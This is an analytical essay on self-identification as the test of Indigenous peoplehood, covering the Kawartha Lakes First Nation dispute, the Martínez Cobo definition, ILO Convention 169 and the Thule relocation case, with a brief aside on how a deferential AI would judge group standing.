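# Self-identification as the test of Indigenous peoplehood, and its strategic use

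## What it means for a group to identify itself as an Indigenous people

Under international law, a main test of whether a group is an Indigenous people is whether it identifies itself as one, but neighbours and governments sometimes reject that claim. In September 2026 the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians, which represents First Nations in Ontario, Canada, warned the public about identity cards from a group that calls itself "Kawartha Lakes First Nation". The association said that no First Nation or government recognises the cards (Powless, 2026, *Fake "Indian" status cards may be circulating*).

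First Nations are the Indigenous nations of Canada other than the Inuit and the Métis, and the term also covers their individual communities. A status card shows that the federal government has registered its holder under the Indian Act, the main Canadian statute on First Nations. The dispute over the Kawartha group dates back to at least April 2024, when the seven Williams Treaties First Nations, whose treaties cover the area, issued a public notice rejecting the group's claims. The city government sided with them. Cearns (2024), in *Kawartha Lakes, First Nations communities distance themselves from "Kawartha Lakes First Nation"*, could not reach the group's leader for comment, so the article presents his opponents' charges without his response.

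### Why the label is worth claiming

In international law, a "people" is a group that holds rights collectively, whereas in everyday English the word means persons. Above all, a people has the right to self-determination, the right to decide its political status and its economic, social and cultural development. Two UN human rights treaties, the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, open with that right. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, affirms it for Indigenous peoples in almost the same words, as a later UN report notes.

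The word "peoples" has no official definition. In the United Nations' *State of the World's Indigenous Peoples*, the secretariat of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues points out that the UN never defined "minorities" either, but has worked with both terms. The difference between them still matters because the UN's declaration on minorities concerns the rights of their individual members, whereas a people holds its rights collectively.

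A United Nations report on religious freedom counts 476 million Indigenous persons in 90 countries. Albert Barume, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, is an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples* (2025) explains to governments unfamiliar with the subject what follows from the label. Many of the consequences concern land. In 1997 the UN committee against racial discrimination called on states to recognise the right of Indigenous peoples to own, develop, control and use their communal lands. The UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights has reasoned that a people needs territory to pursue its own development.

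According to a United Nations paper on participation, the Declaration gives Indigenous peoples a right to take part in decisions that may affect them. The Human Rights Committee goes further and calls for the free, prior and informed consent of a community's members when a measure would interfere with economic activities that matter to their culture. Barume also asks states to recognise and support the institutions through which Indigenous peoples govern and represent themselves.

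These rights look fairly ordinary at the city level. Under the City of Kawartha Lakes' *First Nations Consultation Policy*, officials consult First Nations when someone finds a possible burial ground, when the city writes policy on natural and cultural heritage, and when it returns artefacts and remains. Canada's constitution protects the broader right to be consulted on activities that may harm Aboriginal and treaty rights, and the seven First Nations said that the Kawartha group's claims could disrupt this right. If another group claims the same land, officials have to decide whom to ask and may treat an answer from the wrong group as consultation.

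The label can also determine whether a group gets help. In July 2026 a wildfire destroyed Collins First Nation, a community without road access more than 200 kilometres north of Thunder Bay, Ontario. According to CityNews' *Fire-ravaged First Nations community accuses Ottawa of denying it federal aid* (2026), the federal government recognises the residents as First Nations people under the Indian Act but does not recognise the community, whose leaders have sought recognition for decades. The minister responsible said that Collins fell into a policy gap. Her department promised to meet immediate needs but did not answer reporters who asked whether it would help rebuild.

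### Whether a group is a people, and whether a person belongs to it

Recognition under the Indian Act is narrower than peoplehood in international law, but Collins illustrates a distinction that applies to both, between whether a group has a certain standing and whether a person belongs to such a group. Self-identification is collective when a group says it is an Indigenous people, and individual when a person says he or she belongs to one.

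Whether a person is Indigenous and whether a group is an Indigenous people are separate questions, as an invented example shows. The Osk are 900 people living on a lakeshore. Their ancestors fished there before the present state existed, they have their own council and fishing law, and their neighbours agree that they are a people. Dana, who grew up in the capital, believes from a family story that her great-grandmother was Osk. The council searches, finds no trace of the great-grandmother in any Osk family, and turns Dana down. The Osk's claim to be an Indigenous people is sound, but on the council's evidence Dana's claim to be Osk is not, however sincerely she believes it. Dana then founds a "Lakeshore Nation" with sixty friends. One of them, Petr, is an Osk fisherman whom everyone on the shore has known since he was born. Petr is an Indigenous person, but his membership does not make the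 Lakeshore Nation an Indigenous people, because the people he belongs to is the Osk.

Official texts do not always distinguish a person's self-identification from a group's. The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which Barume cites, protects individual and collective self-identification in a single clause. FIU's *Who are Indigenous Peoples?*, Florida International University's digest of a UN fact sheet, lists criteria for identifying peoples, but the first is a test for persons, which requires that the individual identify as Indigenous and that the community accept him or her as a member. This test is circular when applied to groups, because the community's acceptance counts only if the community is already an Indigenous people. The members of the Lakeshore Nation would not become an Indigenous people by accepting one another. The Martínez Cobo study, the 1980s UN report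 with the most cited working definition of Indigenous peoples, has separate tests for individuals and groups.

So group acceptance, a people's recognition of a person as its member, can settle whether Dana is Osk. Nothing quite like it can settle whether the Osk are an Indigenous people, because no larger body can recognise the Osk in the way the Osk can recognise Dana, although a confederation of neighbouring peoples might come close.

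In the 2024 notice, Alderville First Nation also denied delegating authority to the leader of the Kawartha group. According to the seven First Nations, of which Alderville is one, he had said publicly that it had. Alderville's word on this is close to final, since only Alderville can say whom it appointed, and its answer would hold even if the man were Indigenous and his group a people.

### Who judges a claim, and how a judgment can go wrong

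A group's claim to be an Indigenous people can be judged by the group itself, by other Indigenous peoples, or by an outside authority such as a state, a court or an expert body.

One reason to let a group decide whether it is Indigenous is that it usually knows its own history and customs best. Another is that outsiders decided the fate of Indigenous peoples for centuries, and Barume regards self-identification as a way for them to regain control. ILO Convention 169, a 1989 treaty of the International Labour Organization, makes self-identification a fundamental criterion. The difficulty is that a group gains from being recognised as Indigenous.

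Other Indigenous peoples can object to a claim or vouch for it, a process that can be called "peer challenge". They know the local families and history, but they may also have something to lose. The seven First Nations, for example, assert treaty rights over the same land that the Kawartha group claims. Their main objection is that the group has no connection to any Indigenous community in the region or beyond. Their stake in the land is a reason to examine their objections, but not to presume them wrong.

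Outside verifiers can consult archives, publish their reasons and allow appeals. On the City of Kawartha Lakes' *Indigenous Communities* web page, officials give three reasons for not accepting the Kawartha group: the federal government has not recognised it, no court has affirmed its identity as an Aboriginal people, and it lacks a connection to a historical Indigenous community in the area. Only the third reason is about the group itself. The first two are about recognition by other authorities, and the federal government has not recognised Collins either. The two cases differ most clearly in whether First Nations accept the group. The Anishinabek Nation, a body of 39 First Nations, recognises Collins as a First Nations community and paid for its evacuees' hotel rooms, while seven First Nations and a regional association reject the Kawartha group.

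States also have an interest in who counts as Indigenous, because Indigenous peoples hold many of these rights against the state. Barume reports that several African governments say either that no Indigenous peoples live in their countries or that all their citizens are Indigenous.

Barume proposes that a state start from self-identification and add objective characteristics, above all the historical injustices that the group has suffered. The state's decisions should remain open to challenge in court, and Indigenous organisations should take part when state institutions deal with pretenders, groups that falsely claim to be Indigenous. In *Statement by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples*, Barume (2026) asked states first to acknowledge past injustices, then to grant recognition in law, and finally to provide administrative registration. He also insists that none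 of this gives states a right to define Indigenous peoples. That position is hard to maintain, because a state that turns away a pretender is applying some idea of who is genuine, and someone must already have judged which organisations are "legitimate" enough to help it.

Anyone judging a group's claim to be an Indigenous people can err by accepting a claim that the chosen criteria should have excluded (false inclusion) or by rejecting one that they should have admitted (false exclusion).

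Much of the harm from false inclusion falls on other Indigenous peoples. A chief told a House of Commons committee that false claims erode the credibility of legitimate ones and make it harder to defend rights in court. False claims also cost money. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the largest Inuit advocacy group in Canada, asked the federal government for 10 million Canadian dollars to develop a new identity card. According to Biometric Update's *Advocacy group seeks upgraded ID cards to ease service access*, the group hopes the card will ease access to services and prevent false claims to Inuit status.

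Wrongly denying recognition harms the claimant. If Collins meets the criteria for a First Nation, its residents are suffering from Ottawa's mistake while they try to rebuild. For individuals, the current Canadian dispute is over the "second-generation cutoff", a rule that Parliament introduced in 1985. As the Canadian Press explains in Narcity's *Tory MP says 4,000 letters sent urging Carney to amend Indian Act*, the rule denies status to someone who has at least one grandparent and one parent without it. Goldsworthy, in *Sask First Nation urges Ottawa to end Indian Act status cutoff*, reports the complaint of the Lac La Ronge Indian Band in Saskatchewan that federal registration rules treat siblings and cousins within the nation differently. Denying status to enough individuals can also end the recognised existence of their group, and some chiefs fear that their communities could have no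 federally recognised members left in the next generation.

Groups make mistakes about their own members too. Lee and Horn-Miller (2022) studied First Nations that control their membership under section 10 of the Indian Act. They found that these bands had included many people but excluded others who should belong under kinship laws. The research was exploratory, and some bands may have rewritten their membership codes since filing them with the government.

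Whether a refusal is an error depends on the criteria. An official who applies the statute's cutoff correctly makes no mistake under the statute, but may wrongly refuse every grandchild who fails the formula if belonging rests on ancestry, family and history, as Lac La Ronge members said it does. The Permanent Forum's secretariat made a related point about groups, that any single definition of Indigenous peoples will include too many or too few. With the same evidence, a stricter test accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, while better evidence can reduce both errors.

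### Strategic claims and false claims

A strategic claim to Indigenous identity is one that someone makes to gain something, and it may be true or false. The Osk might declare themselves an Indigenous people in the same week that a mining company applies for a permit on their lake, and the declaration would be both strategic and true. A sincere claim can also be mistaken, as Dana's first claim was.

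A group's motive for identifying as Indigenous is weak evidence of whether its claim is true. Suppose that nine in ten groups with true claims want land, money or a say in decisions, and that all groups with false claims do. Learning that a group wants these things would then multiply the odds that its claim is false by only 10/9, or about 1.1.

The meaning of "Indigenous peoples" now also includes the purpose for which groups use the term. Barume calls it a demand for redress by distinct peoples who have suffered particular injustices, and he notes that many Asian communities identify themselves this way to seek that redress. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, describes it as a term marginalised groups can use to call attention to their situation and seek dialogue with their governments. On this understanding, a group that adopts the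 label to recover its land is using it for its intended purpose.

The vocabulary of Indigenous identity is recent, which can explain why a group first calls itself Indigenous only after the word has acquired legal force, though the timing may still look suspicious. The UN began its first study of discrimination against Indigenous populations only in 1972, and before then a people with a grievance had to put it in other terms. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, travelled to Geneva to plead the cause of the Six Nations of the Iroquois before the League of Nations. He waited a year for a hearing and left without one. He wanted something from the League, but that is no reason to doubt that the Six Nations existed.

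Rewards probably increase the number of false claims. The chief who addressed the House of Commons committee spoke of a rising trend, and valuable rights are likely to attract some pretenders. This is a good reason to check claims more carefully when more depends on them, but it doesn't show whether any particular claim is true.

### A system that defers to groups

A superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would face the same problems. Under some proposals, such a system would practice deference, acting on what people or groups choose even where it would have chosen otherwise. If its builders meant it to defer to groups as well as individuals, it would have to know which groups exist and who speaks for them. It would need some way to decide whether the Kawartha group has standing, the right to be heard in a decision, and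 how much weight the group's choice should carry. It would also have to find out whether a man who claims Alderville's authority has it. Recognizing an invented group could give its inventor influence over other people's land, while a community like Collins, if wrongly excluded, could be left without a say over its own shoreline and possibly with no higher authority to appeal to.

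## The Martínez Cobo study

From the 1880s until the 1970s, governments alone decided which groups international law treated as indigenous. *Standard-Setting Activities* (Daes, 1996) traces how the word's meaning changed. Erica-Irene Daes chaired the UN Working Group on Indigenous Populations, a panel of five experts that first met in 1982. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where the Great Powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, "indigenous populations" meant Africans under colonial rule. Race mattered as well as conquest, since nobody extended the conference's promise of protection to the Dutch settlers whom Britain conquered in the Boer War.

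Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations added a judgement about capacity, describing the indigenous populations of colonies as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. The article applied to whole territories, so whether a people counted as indigenous could depend on a colonial border. The League treated Namibia as indigenous and put it under South African administration, but did not regard the African population of South Africa itself as indigenous.

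In the Americas, "indigenous" referred to groups inside independent states. The Pan-American Union, the forerunner of the Organization of American States, resolved in 1938 that descendants of the first inhabitants had a preferential right to public protection, to offset "the deficiency in their physical and intellectual development". The Union aimed to integrate them completely into national life.

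In 1957 the International Labour Organization wrote a similar judgement into a binding treaty, Convention 107. It covered "tribal" populations that lived under their own customs or special laws and whose social and economic conditions were "at a less advanced stage" than their neighbours'. Those descended from the inhabitants at the time of conquest or colonisation also counted as indigenous, but both categories had the same rights. Twenty-seven states ratified the treaty. A group's view of itself did not affect whether it qualified, and a group could lose its protection by prospering. The ILO dropped the phrase "less advanced stage" when it replaced the treaty with Convention 169 in 1989.

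### Commission, countries and authorship

The UN had done little about Indigenous populations before 1970. Bolivia proposed a sub-commission on aboriginal populations in 1948, but other delegations reduced the idea to a resolution on study and assistance. Martínez Cobo's *Study of the Problem of Discrimination against Indigenous Populations* (1987) reports that the resolution's only practical result was a campaign against chewing coca leaf in Bolivia and Peru.

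In August 1970 a UN expert body, the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, recommended a complete study. The Economic and Social Council authorised it in May 1971, and three months later the Sub-Commission appointed José R. Martínez Cobo as Special Rapporteur. His preliminary report is dated June 1972. The Sub-Commission received the final report in 24 documents between 1981 and 1984, and the UN printed the conclusions as a separate volume in 1987.

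Martínez Cobo asked every UN member state for information and covered the 37 countries for which he received enough, none of them in Africa. The replies about African countries denied that indigenous populations existed there, described every group as indigenous, or did both. Barume still hears the same answers four decades later. Martínez Cobo believed that some African groups should count as indigenous, and he suggested studying them separately, perhaps with a slightly modified definition. His method had a serious weakness, because a government could keep its groups out of the study by denying that they existed.

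Augusto Willemsen Díaz, a Guatemalan who worked for the UN, probably drafted the study that carries Martínez Cobo's name. In *El legado de Augusto Willemsen en la ONU para los Pueblos Indígenas*, Rangel reports an interview in which Willemsen Díaz claimed to have written the whole text. By his account, Martínez Cobo held the title of Special Rapporteur because UN hierarchy required it, and Willemsen Díaz had to accompany him everywhere and tell him what to say. The account is Willemsen Díaz's own, and Rangel, an admirer, does not give Martínez Cobo's side. *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007)*, an article on a human-rights history website, also names Willemsen Díaz as the author. Formally, the opinions are the Special Rapporteur's, according to a note in the printed volume.

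If Willemsen Díaz was the author, he probably chose the definition's words deliberately. According to Rangel, Willemsen Díaz worked with Indigenous activists to have UN documents call these groups "peoples", so that they could claim the self-determination that international law already promised to peoples. In 1970 he put both "peoples" and "self-determination" into an earlier UN report. Hardly anyone noticed until a lawyer asked, out of curiosity, what Indigenous self-determination would look like. Experts from the United States and Canada then blocked the idea. The later study still has "populations" in its title, but its definition begins with "Indigenous communities, peoples and nations".

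### The working definition

The study started from a definition that an observer could apply without asking the group anything, which Daes (1995) reprints in an earlier paper also titled *Standard-Setting Activities*. The 1972 version defined indigenous populations as the descendants of those who lived in a country when people of another culture arrived and subdued them, provided that the descendants still lived more by their own customs than by the country's institutions. Martínez Cobo extended this to isolated groups that nobody had conquered but that also descended from earlier inhabitants, had kept their customs, and lived, at least formally, under a state whose culture was alien to them.

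He then compared the definitions in use in the 37 countries. Most gave great importance to ancestry, culture and language, but self-identification and acceptance by the group were gaining ground. By the end of the study, Martínez Cobo held that Indigenous communities themselves must settle the definition, and he admitted he was tempted to add nothing more. He still offered a "purely provisional" formulation, partly because his preliminary report had promised one and partly because he thought that anyone who enforces the rights of Indigenous populations has to know which groups hold them.

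The formulation, in paragraph 379 of the final volume, has four elements. Indigenous communities, peoples and nations have historical continuity with the societies that developed on their territories before invasion and colonisation. They consider themselves distinct from the rest of the society that now prevails there. They are not dominant at present. They are determined to preserve their ancestral territories and ethnic identity and pass them on to later generations, as the basis of their existence as peoples with their own institutions and laws.

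A group can settle whether it considers itself distinct by saying so. If the Osk, the invented lakeshore people from the previous section, think of themselves as different from the inland farmers, no archival record can prove that they don't. An outsider could only check whether the council's statement reflects what the 900 members think.

The determination to pass on territory and identity is also a state of mind, though conduct can cast doubt on it, for instance if a council claims a shore in court while selling it plot by plot. Whether the territory is ancestral is a question of fact that does not depend on how determined Dana's Lakeshore Nation may be to pass the shore on to its children.

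Non-dominance needs outside evidence, which is often easy to find. Daes mentioned lower incomes, higher unemployment, worse health, less access to education, weak political representation and a lack of recognised title to land.

The Lakeshore Nation, a new association of sixty people, meets the condition of non-dominance too. If its members are sincere, it also meets the conditions of distinctness and determination. Only historical continuity separates it from the Osk, so the definition depends almost entirely on that element to exclude false claims. The Osk may be the best witnesses to their own past, but saying that they descend from an earlier lakeshore society does not make it true.

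### What counts as continuity

In paragraph 380 Martínez Cobo listed factors that can establish continuity. One of them is enough, if it has persisted for an extended period and still does:

- occupation of at least part of the ancestral lands
- ancestry shared with the original occupants
- culture, either in general or in forms such as religion, a tribal system, membership of an Indigenous community, dress or livelihood
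- language, whether as the only language, the mother tongue or the one that people normally speak at home
- residence in particular parts of the country or regions of the world
- other relevant factors

This low bar protects groups that have lost a great deal, because a people without its land or language can still rely on ancestry. But taken literally, residence alone would admit almost any old village in the right region, and "other relevant factors" could admit nearly anything. Martínez Cobo also didn't specify how long an "extended period" is or how many members must show a factor. Petr, the Osk fisherman who joined the Lakeshore Nation, has both the ancestry and the residence. If one such member were enough, the Lakeshore Nation would qualify. A sensible verifier would ask whether the group as a whole shares a past, but would have to read that condition into the text.

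### The test for individuals

Under Martínez Cobo's separate test for individuals, a person must identify as Indigenous, and an Indigenous population must accept him or her as a member. Dana identified as Osk, but she fails the test because the council turned her down. A woman with four Osk grandparents who does not think of herself as Indigenous also fails. Descent is not a condition, so the Osk could make an outsider Indigenous by adopting him.

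Martínez Cobo chose this test because it leaves communities the "sovereign right and power to decide who belongs to them", without outside interference. He drew on social scientists who had concluded that an ethnic group exists as long as its members consider themselves different from the groups around them. If the members draw the boundary, officials with genealogical records do not know better than they do who belongs. In his view, the group may adopt or expel people, change its rules and choose its representatives, and no state may interfere with its power over membership by legislation or other means. He also thought the communities' own decisions were the most effective basis for a census.

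A Canadian case from the same period illustrates the interference that worried him. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost the legal right to live on the Tobique Reserve because she had married a non-Indian. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her group. Daes noted that there was no evidence that the band objected to her living there.

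Martínez Cobo's test would have given her no remedy if the band itself had rejected her. Lee and Horn-Miller found that some First Nations leave out people who belong under kinship laws, and the test offers them nothing either. Martínez Cobo wrote that "artificial, arbitrary or manipulatory" definitions must be rejected, but he did not say who should reject them.

### Where the definition is circular

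Martínez Cobo defined Indigenous groups separately from their individual members, so a group cannot qualify merely because its members accept one another. The definition is still partly circular, because it lists "membership of an indigenous community" among the cultural signs of continuity. A group that relied on this sign would have to assume it was Indigenous in order to prove it. A verifier can easily avoid the problem by ignoring the phrase and using the other factors.

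Ancestry is harder to verify. To check whether a group descends from the original occupants, a verifier needs to know who its members are, and under the study the group decides that. A group could therefore pass by recruiting people with the right ancestry. If the Lakeshore Nation signed up a hundred people with Osk grandparents, most of its members would have Osk ancestry, even though Dana founded the group last year. The requirement of an extended period does not clearly prevent this, because members of a new association can have ancestry going back generations. A verifier would also have to check whether the members' ancestors had lived as a community.

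Martínez Cobo's statement that Indigenous peoples have the right to define "what and who is indigenous" raises a similar difficulty. A group whose status is in dispute cannot invoke this right without assuming that it is an Indigenous people. The statement could instead mean that peoples whose status nobody disputes may judge new claimants, which would be a form of peer challenge. His next sentence supports this reading, since it adds the power to determine what or who is *not* indigenous. But then some other standard must have identified the peoples who judge. Daes quotes a related question from Hatano, a member of the Working Group. Indigenous organisations did not want a definition, yet they put the world's Indigenous population at about 300 million, and he asked how they had arrived at that figure without a yardstick.

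### Peoples whose continuity was broken

José Bengoa, an alternate member of the Working Group, thought it dangerous to require historical continuity. He pointed out that many Indigenous peoples had lost their lands through forced removal or now lived in cities, but had kept their identity.

The list of factors resolves part of this objection, because a people can show continuity without occupying its land. Suppose a dam floods the Osk shore and the state scatters the 900 Osk among four towns. They still share ancestry and, for a generation or two, a language. The objection is much stronger a century later, when the language has died out, the parish registers have burned and the Osk have only their memories and their wish to remain Osk. Whether these count as "other relevant factors" would depend on who was judging.

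Martínez Cobo described how Indigenous peoples had lost much of their land and how the law, the media and public education had undermined their cultures and institutions. Such policies destroy the evidence that a continuity test requires, so the test is most likely to wrongly exclude the peoples who suffered most from them. Abandoning the test would be worse, because nothing else in the definition excludes the Lakeshore Nation. It would be better to let a group prove the removal instead of continuity, since the state that carried it out may have kept records.

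Bengoa also regarded non-dominance as true of most Indigenous peoples but not necessarily part of what makes them Indigenous. Daes similarly argued that a group would not cease to be Indigenous if measures to realise its rights ended its non-dominance. She read the working definition as combining two elements from Convention 107, distinctness and a history of colonisation, with three additions: non-dominance, a relationship with ancestral land, and distinctness that the group has chosen. She thought Martínez Cobo's presentation of the additions suggested that they were neither necessary nor sufficient.

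Daes is right on the merits that non-dominance should not be a necessary condition, although paragraph 379 includes it without any hint that it is optional. If it were necessary, a people could lose its rights by using them successfully, much as a group could outgrow the protection of Convention 107. Her reading works less well for voluntary distinctness. If a group's own wish to be distinct were unnecessary, a state could impose the label "Indigenous" on people who did not want it, and Martínez Cobo was trying to prevent such definition by outsiders. Daes herself included voluntary distinctness among the four factors she proposed at the end of her paper.

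Many Indigenous representatives found the definition useful despite these problems. A representative of the Sámi Council told the Working Group that the definition's criteria were adequate to determine whether a person or community was Indigenous. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *The Concept of Indigenous Peoples* (2004) records that Indigenous delegates at a preparatory meeting in July 1996 endorsed Martínez Cobo's concept of "indigenous" and, in the same statement, rejected any attempt by governments to define Indigenous peoples.

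## ILO Convention 169 and the Uummannaq decision

The Martínez Cobo study was not binding on governments. Two years after the UN printed its conclusions, the ILO's *Convention (No. 169) concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989) made self-identification part of a legal test. The treaty abandoned Convention 107's aim of assimilation. It binds only the states that ratify it. Twenty had done so by 2009, according to the ILO's guide *Indigenous & Tribal Peoples' Rights in Practice* (2009), and Germany became the 24th in 2021.

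### The clauses of Article 1

Article 1(1) covers both tribal and indigenous peoples. Under clause (a), a tribal people differs from the rest of the country's population in its social, cultural and economic conditions, and lives at least partly under its own customs or special laws. It does not matter when its ancestors arrived. In 2005 the ILO's Committee of Experts, which monitors how states apply the organisation's treaties, considered two Colombian communities of African descent, Curbaradó and Jiguamiandó. The committee concluded that they appeared to qualify as tribal, although they could hardly claim descent from Colombia's pre-conquest inhabitants.

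Clause (b) covers indigenous peoples and does depend on history. They must descend from the populations that lived in the country, or in the region it belongs to, at the time of conquest, colonisation or the establishment of the present state boundaries. Because the clause includes the setting of boundaries, it also covers groups in countries that no European power colonised. An indigenous people must also retain "some or all" of its own social, economic, cultural and political institutions, whatever its legal status. The Osk, the invented lakeshore people, would meet this requirement if they kept only their fishing law, even if the state had abolished their council. They would fail if they had kept only their ancestry, although ancestry alone could establish continuity on Martínez Cobo's list.

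Indigenous and tribal peoples have the same rights under the convention, so a group rarely gains by being one rather than the other.

Article 1(2) then makes self-identification as indigenous or tribal "a fundamental criterion" for determining which groups the convention covers.

Article 1(3) provides that the convention's use of the word "peoples" has no implications for the rights that international law attaches to the term, the most important of which is self-determination. A group therefore cannot derive a right to self-determination from Convention 169, though it keeps any such right it has from another source. The later UN Declaration expressly recognizes Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination.

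The saving clause does not weaken the rights in the convention itself. Article 14 requires states to recognise these peoples' ownership and possession of the lands they traditionally occupy. Article 16 allows states to relocate them only as an exceptional measure and gives them the right to return, whenever possible, once the reasons for it have ended.

### One criterion among several

Self-identification is a "fundamental" criterion, but it is only one criterion and applies alongside the definitions in Article 1(1). The ILO's guide calls those definitions the objective criteria and self-identification the subjective one, and treats the two as complementary. Dana's Lakeshore Nation meets the subjective criterion by calling itself Indigenous, but it fails the objective ones because an association founded last year has no older institutions to retain and its sixty members live much as their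 neighbours do.

Daes thought that Article 1(2) blurred the difference between indigenous and tribal peoples, and also that self-identification was not sufficient in itself. These views are consistent if self-identification lets a group choose its label but does not exempt it from meeting the definitions. The people of Curbaradó could call themselves indigenous instead of tribal and have the same rights, whereas the Lakeshore Nation would gain nothing by using either word.

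The text leaves open whether self-identification is necessary. If it were, a people that avoided all contact with outsiders would have no protection, because it would never have told anyone that it was Indigenous. A better reading is that a state may not impose the label on a group that refuses it, but may protect a silent group that meets the objective criteria.

The Committee of Experts has accepted very little proof of self-identification. In the Colombian case, representatives of the two communities had helped prepare the submission, and the committee inferred that the communities identified themselves as tribal because they were asking for the convention to apply to them. On this reasoning, making a claim is enough to meet Article 1(2), even if the claim is strategic. Almost every group that comes forward will pass this test, so the objective criteria have to exclude nearly all the false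 claims.

The guide also asks whether a person identifies as belonging to a people, although Article 1(2) mentions only groups. Unlike Martínez Cobo's definition, the convention has no separate test for individuals.

### Registers, censuses and language tests

In most of the comments on Article 1 that the guide reports, the Committee of Experts pressed states to apply the convention to more people. Mexico had relied mainly on language to identify its Indigenous population since its first formal census in 1895. A survey in 2000 added a category for people who belonged to an Indigenous group but did not speak its language. The committee asked the government whether the convention protected these people, and pointed out that Article 1 does not mention language. The government said that many Indigenous people had left their communities and lost their languages in a process it called "de-indianization".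 A language test would therefore have denied protection to people who had lost their languages through assimilation.

In 2006 the committee objected to how some Argentine provinces handled Indigenous communities' applications for legal personality as civil associations. Founding an association implies creating a new group, whereas the convention recognises groups that already exist. The committee also noted with interest a court decision in Chaco Province, which ordered the province to set up a register with only "declaratory effect", meaning that it records a community's existence but does not create the community. A community that meets the criteria would then have its rights under the convention before it was registered, and a state could not avoid its duties by failing to register it.

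This principle protects the Osk from a hostile registrar, but an honest registrar cannot use it to decide whom to register. The Lakeshore Nation really is a new association, and someone has to find that out before refusing to register it as an older community.

Paraguay's 2002 census counted the Indigenous population by region and ethnic group, but the country's law on Indigenous communities did not include self-identification as a criterion. The committee asked the government to add it, in consultation with Indigenous people. A state that ratifies the convention thus has to write self-identification into its law as well as apply the objective criteria.

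A register can also draw the lines between peoples in the wrong places, as Nepal's experience shows. In 2009 its official list contained 59 Indigenous groups. Some unlisted groups claimed to be Indigenous, and some communities the state had listed under a larger group's name claimed to be separate peoples. The guide traces these disputes largely to how Nepal organised representation and access to government services. If each listed group gets a seat, a community inside a larger group has a reason to ask for its own entry, whether or not it was always distinct.

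### The village that had to move

The Inughuit, also known as the Thule Tribe, are Inuit hunters and fishers in north-west Greenland. Like the Nepalese claims, their dispute with Denmark depended on whether they were a separate people or part of a larger one. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hingitaq 53 and Others v. Denmark* (2006) summarises the history as the Inughuit presented it.

The Inughuit lived in complete isolation until 1818. The Danish explorer Knud Rasmussen opened a trading station in 1909, and Denmark added the Thule District to its colony in 1921. In 1927 Rasmussen established a Hunters' Council, which adopted laws for the area.

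Under a 1951 defence treaty, the United States built an air base among the Inughuit's hunting grounds, close to the village of Uummannaq. Two years later it asked to extend the base over the whole peninsula for anti-aircraft artillery, and Denmark agreed. The villagers learned on 25 May 1953 that they had to leave. Within days, 116 people from 26 families left by dog sled while the sea ice still held, leaving behind their houses, school, hospital, church and graveyard. Most settled at Qaanaaq, more than 100 kilometres to the north, and lived in tents until September.

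The Hunters' Council formally asked for compensation in 1959 and 1960 but never received a decision. The authorities said the file had disappeared, but it turned up in 2000. In 1996 a group called Hingitaq 53 took the Danish Prime Minister's Office to court. Nunatsiaq News' *ICC president welcomes Danish apology for Thule relocation* translates the group's name as "the 1953 exiles". The Inughuit wanted compensation and the right to live in their old village again and to move and hunt throughout the Thule District.

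The High Court of Eastern Denmark ruled in August 1999 that the population at the time of the relocation could be regarded as a tribal people under Article 1(1)(a). It awarded 500,000 Danish kroner, about 67,000 euros, to the tribe as a whole, and 15,000 or 25,000 kroner to individuals who were at least four years old when they had to leave. It refused to grant rights to return and to hunt throughout the district, because they were incompatible with the base. Two weeks later the Danish prime minister apologised for the relocation.

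### The ILO committee's reasoning

Also in 1999, the Greenlandic trade union confederation SIK complained to the ILO that Denmark had failed to identify and protect the land that the people of Uummannaq had traditionally occupied. Only employers' and workers' organisations can bring such complaints, which may explain why a union brought this one. A committee that the ILO set up for the case, separate from the Committee of Experts, reported in March 2001. *Comments from Denmark and Greenland to the report of the Special Rapporteur* (2023) reproduces the main paragraphs of the committee's report.

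The committee began with the undisputed facts. The Inuit of Uummannaq shared the origin and language of other Greenlanders, hunted, trapped and fished as they did, and identified themselves as Greenlanders. Before 1953 they had at times been cut off from other settlements, but modern transport and communications had ended their isolation. Their social, economic, cultural and political conditions did not distinguish them from other Greenlanders, but did distinguish Greenlanders as a whole from the inhabitants of Denmark and the Faroe Islands.

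The committee then considered how much weight to give the Uummannaq inhabitants' view of themselves. It held that Article 1(2) concerns self-identification as indigenous or tribal, and not necessarily a feeling of being a different people from the rest of a country's Indigenous population. It saw no basis for treating the inhabitants as a separate people.

This reading fits the words of the clause. Suppose 120 Osk on the north shore announce that they are a separate people. Nobody doubts that they are Indigenous, so their announcement adds nothing on the point Article 1(2) covers. Their dispute with the other 780 is over whether the Osk are one people or two.

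The objective criteria do not settle such a dispute either. Clause (a) compares a group with "other sections of the national community", which could mean the other Osk or only the non-Indigenous majority. Clause (b) requires no comparison, so if the north shore has its own fishing council, both the 120 and the 900 could satisfy it, as a smaller people within a larger one.

The committee's finding that the villagers identified themselves as Greenlanders is also weaker than it looks. A person can be both Inughuit and a Greenlander, just as a north-shore fisher can be Osk. The complaint came from a union for all of Greenland, whereas in the Danish courts the Inughuit spoke for themselves and said they saw themselves as one distinct Indigenous people.

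The committee added that its finding might not matter, since nothing in the convention suggested that "only distinct peoples may make land claims". It had other reasons for not calling for separate land. The former residents had received compensation, and they and their children had resettled elsewhere in Greenland or in Denmark. Greenlanders traditionally hold land collectively, and the committee thought marking off an area for one group would undermine that system. It regarded all of Greenland as land the Inuit traditionally occupied.

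### The Danish Supreme Court

On appeal the Inughuit changed their argument and claimed to be a distinct indigenous people under clause (b). They argued that they were descended from the people who lived in the Thule District when Denmark colonised it in 1921, and that they had kept some of their own institutions. They also raised their claim for the tribe's losses to 235 million kroner.

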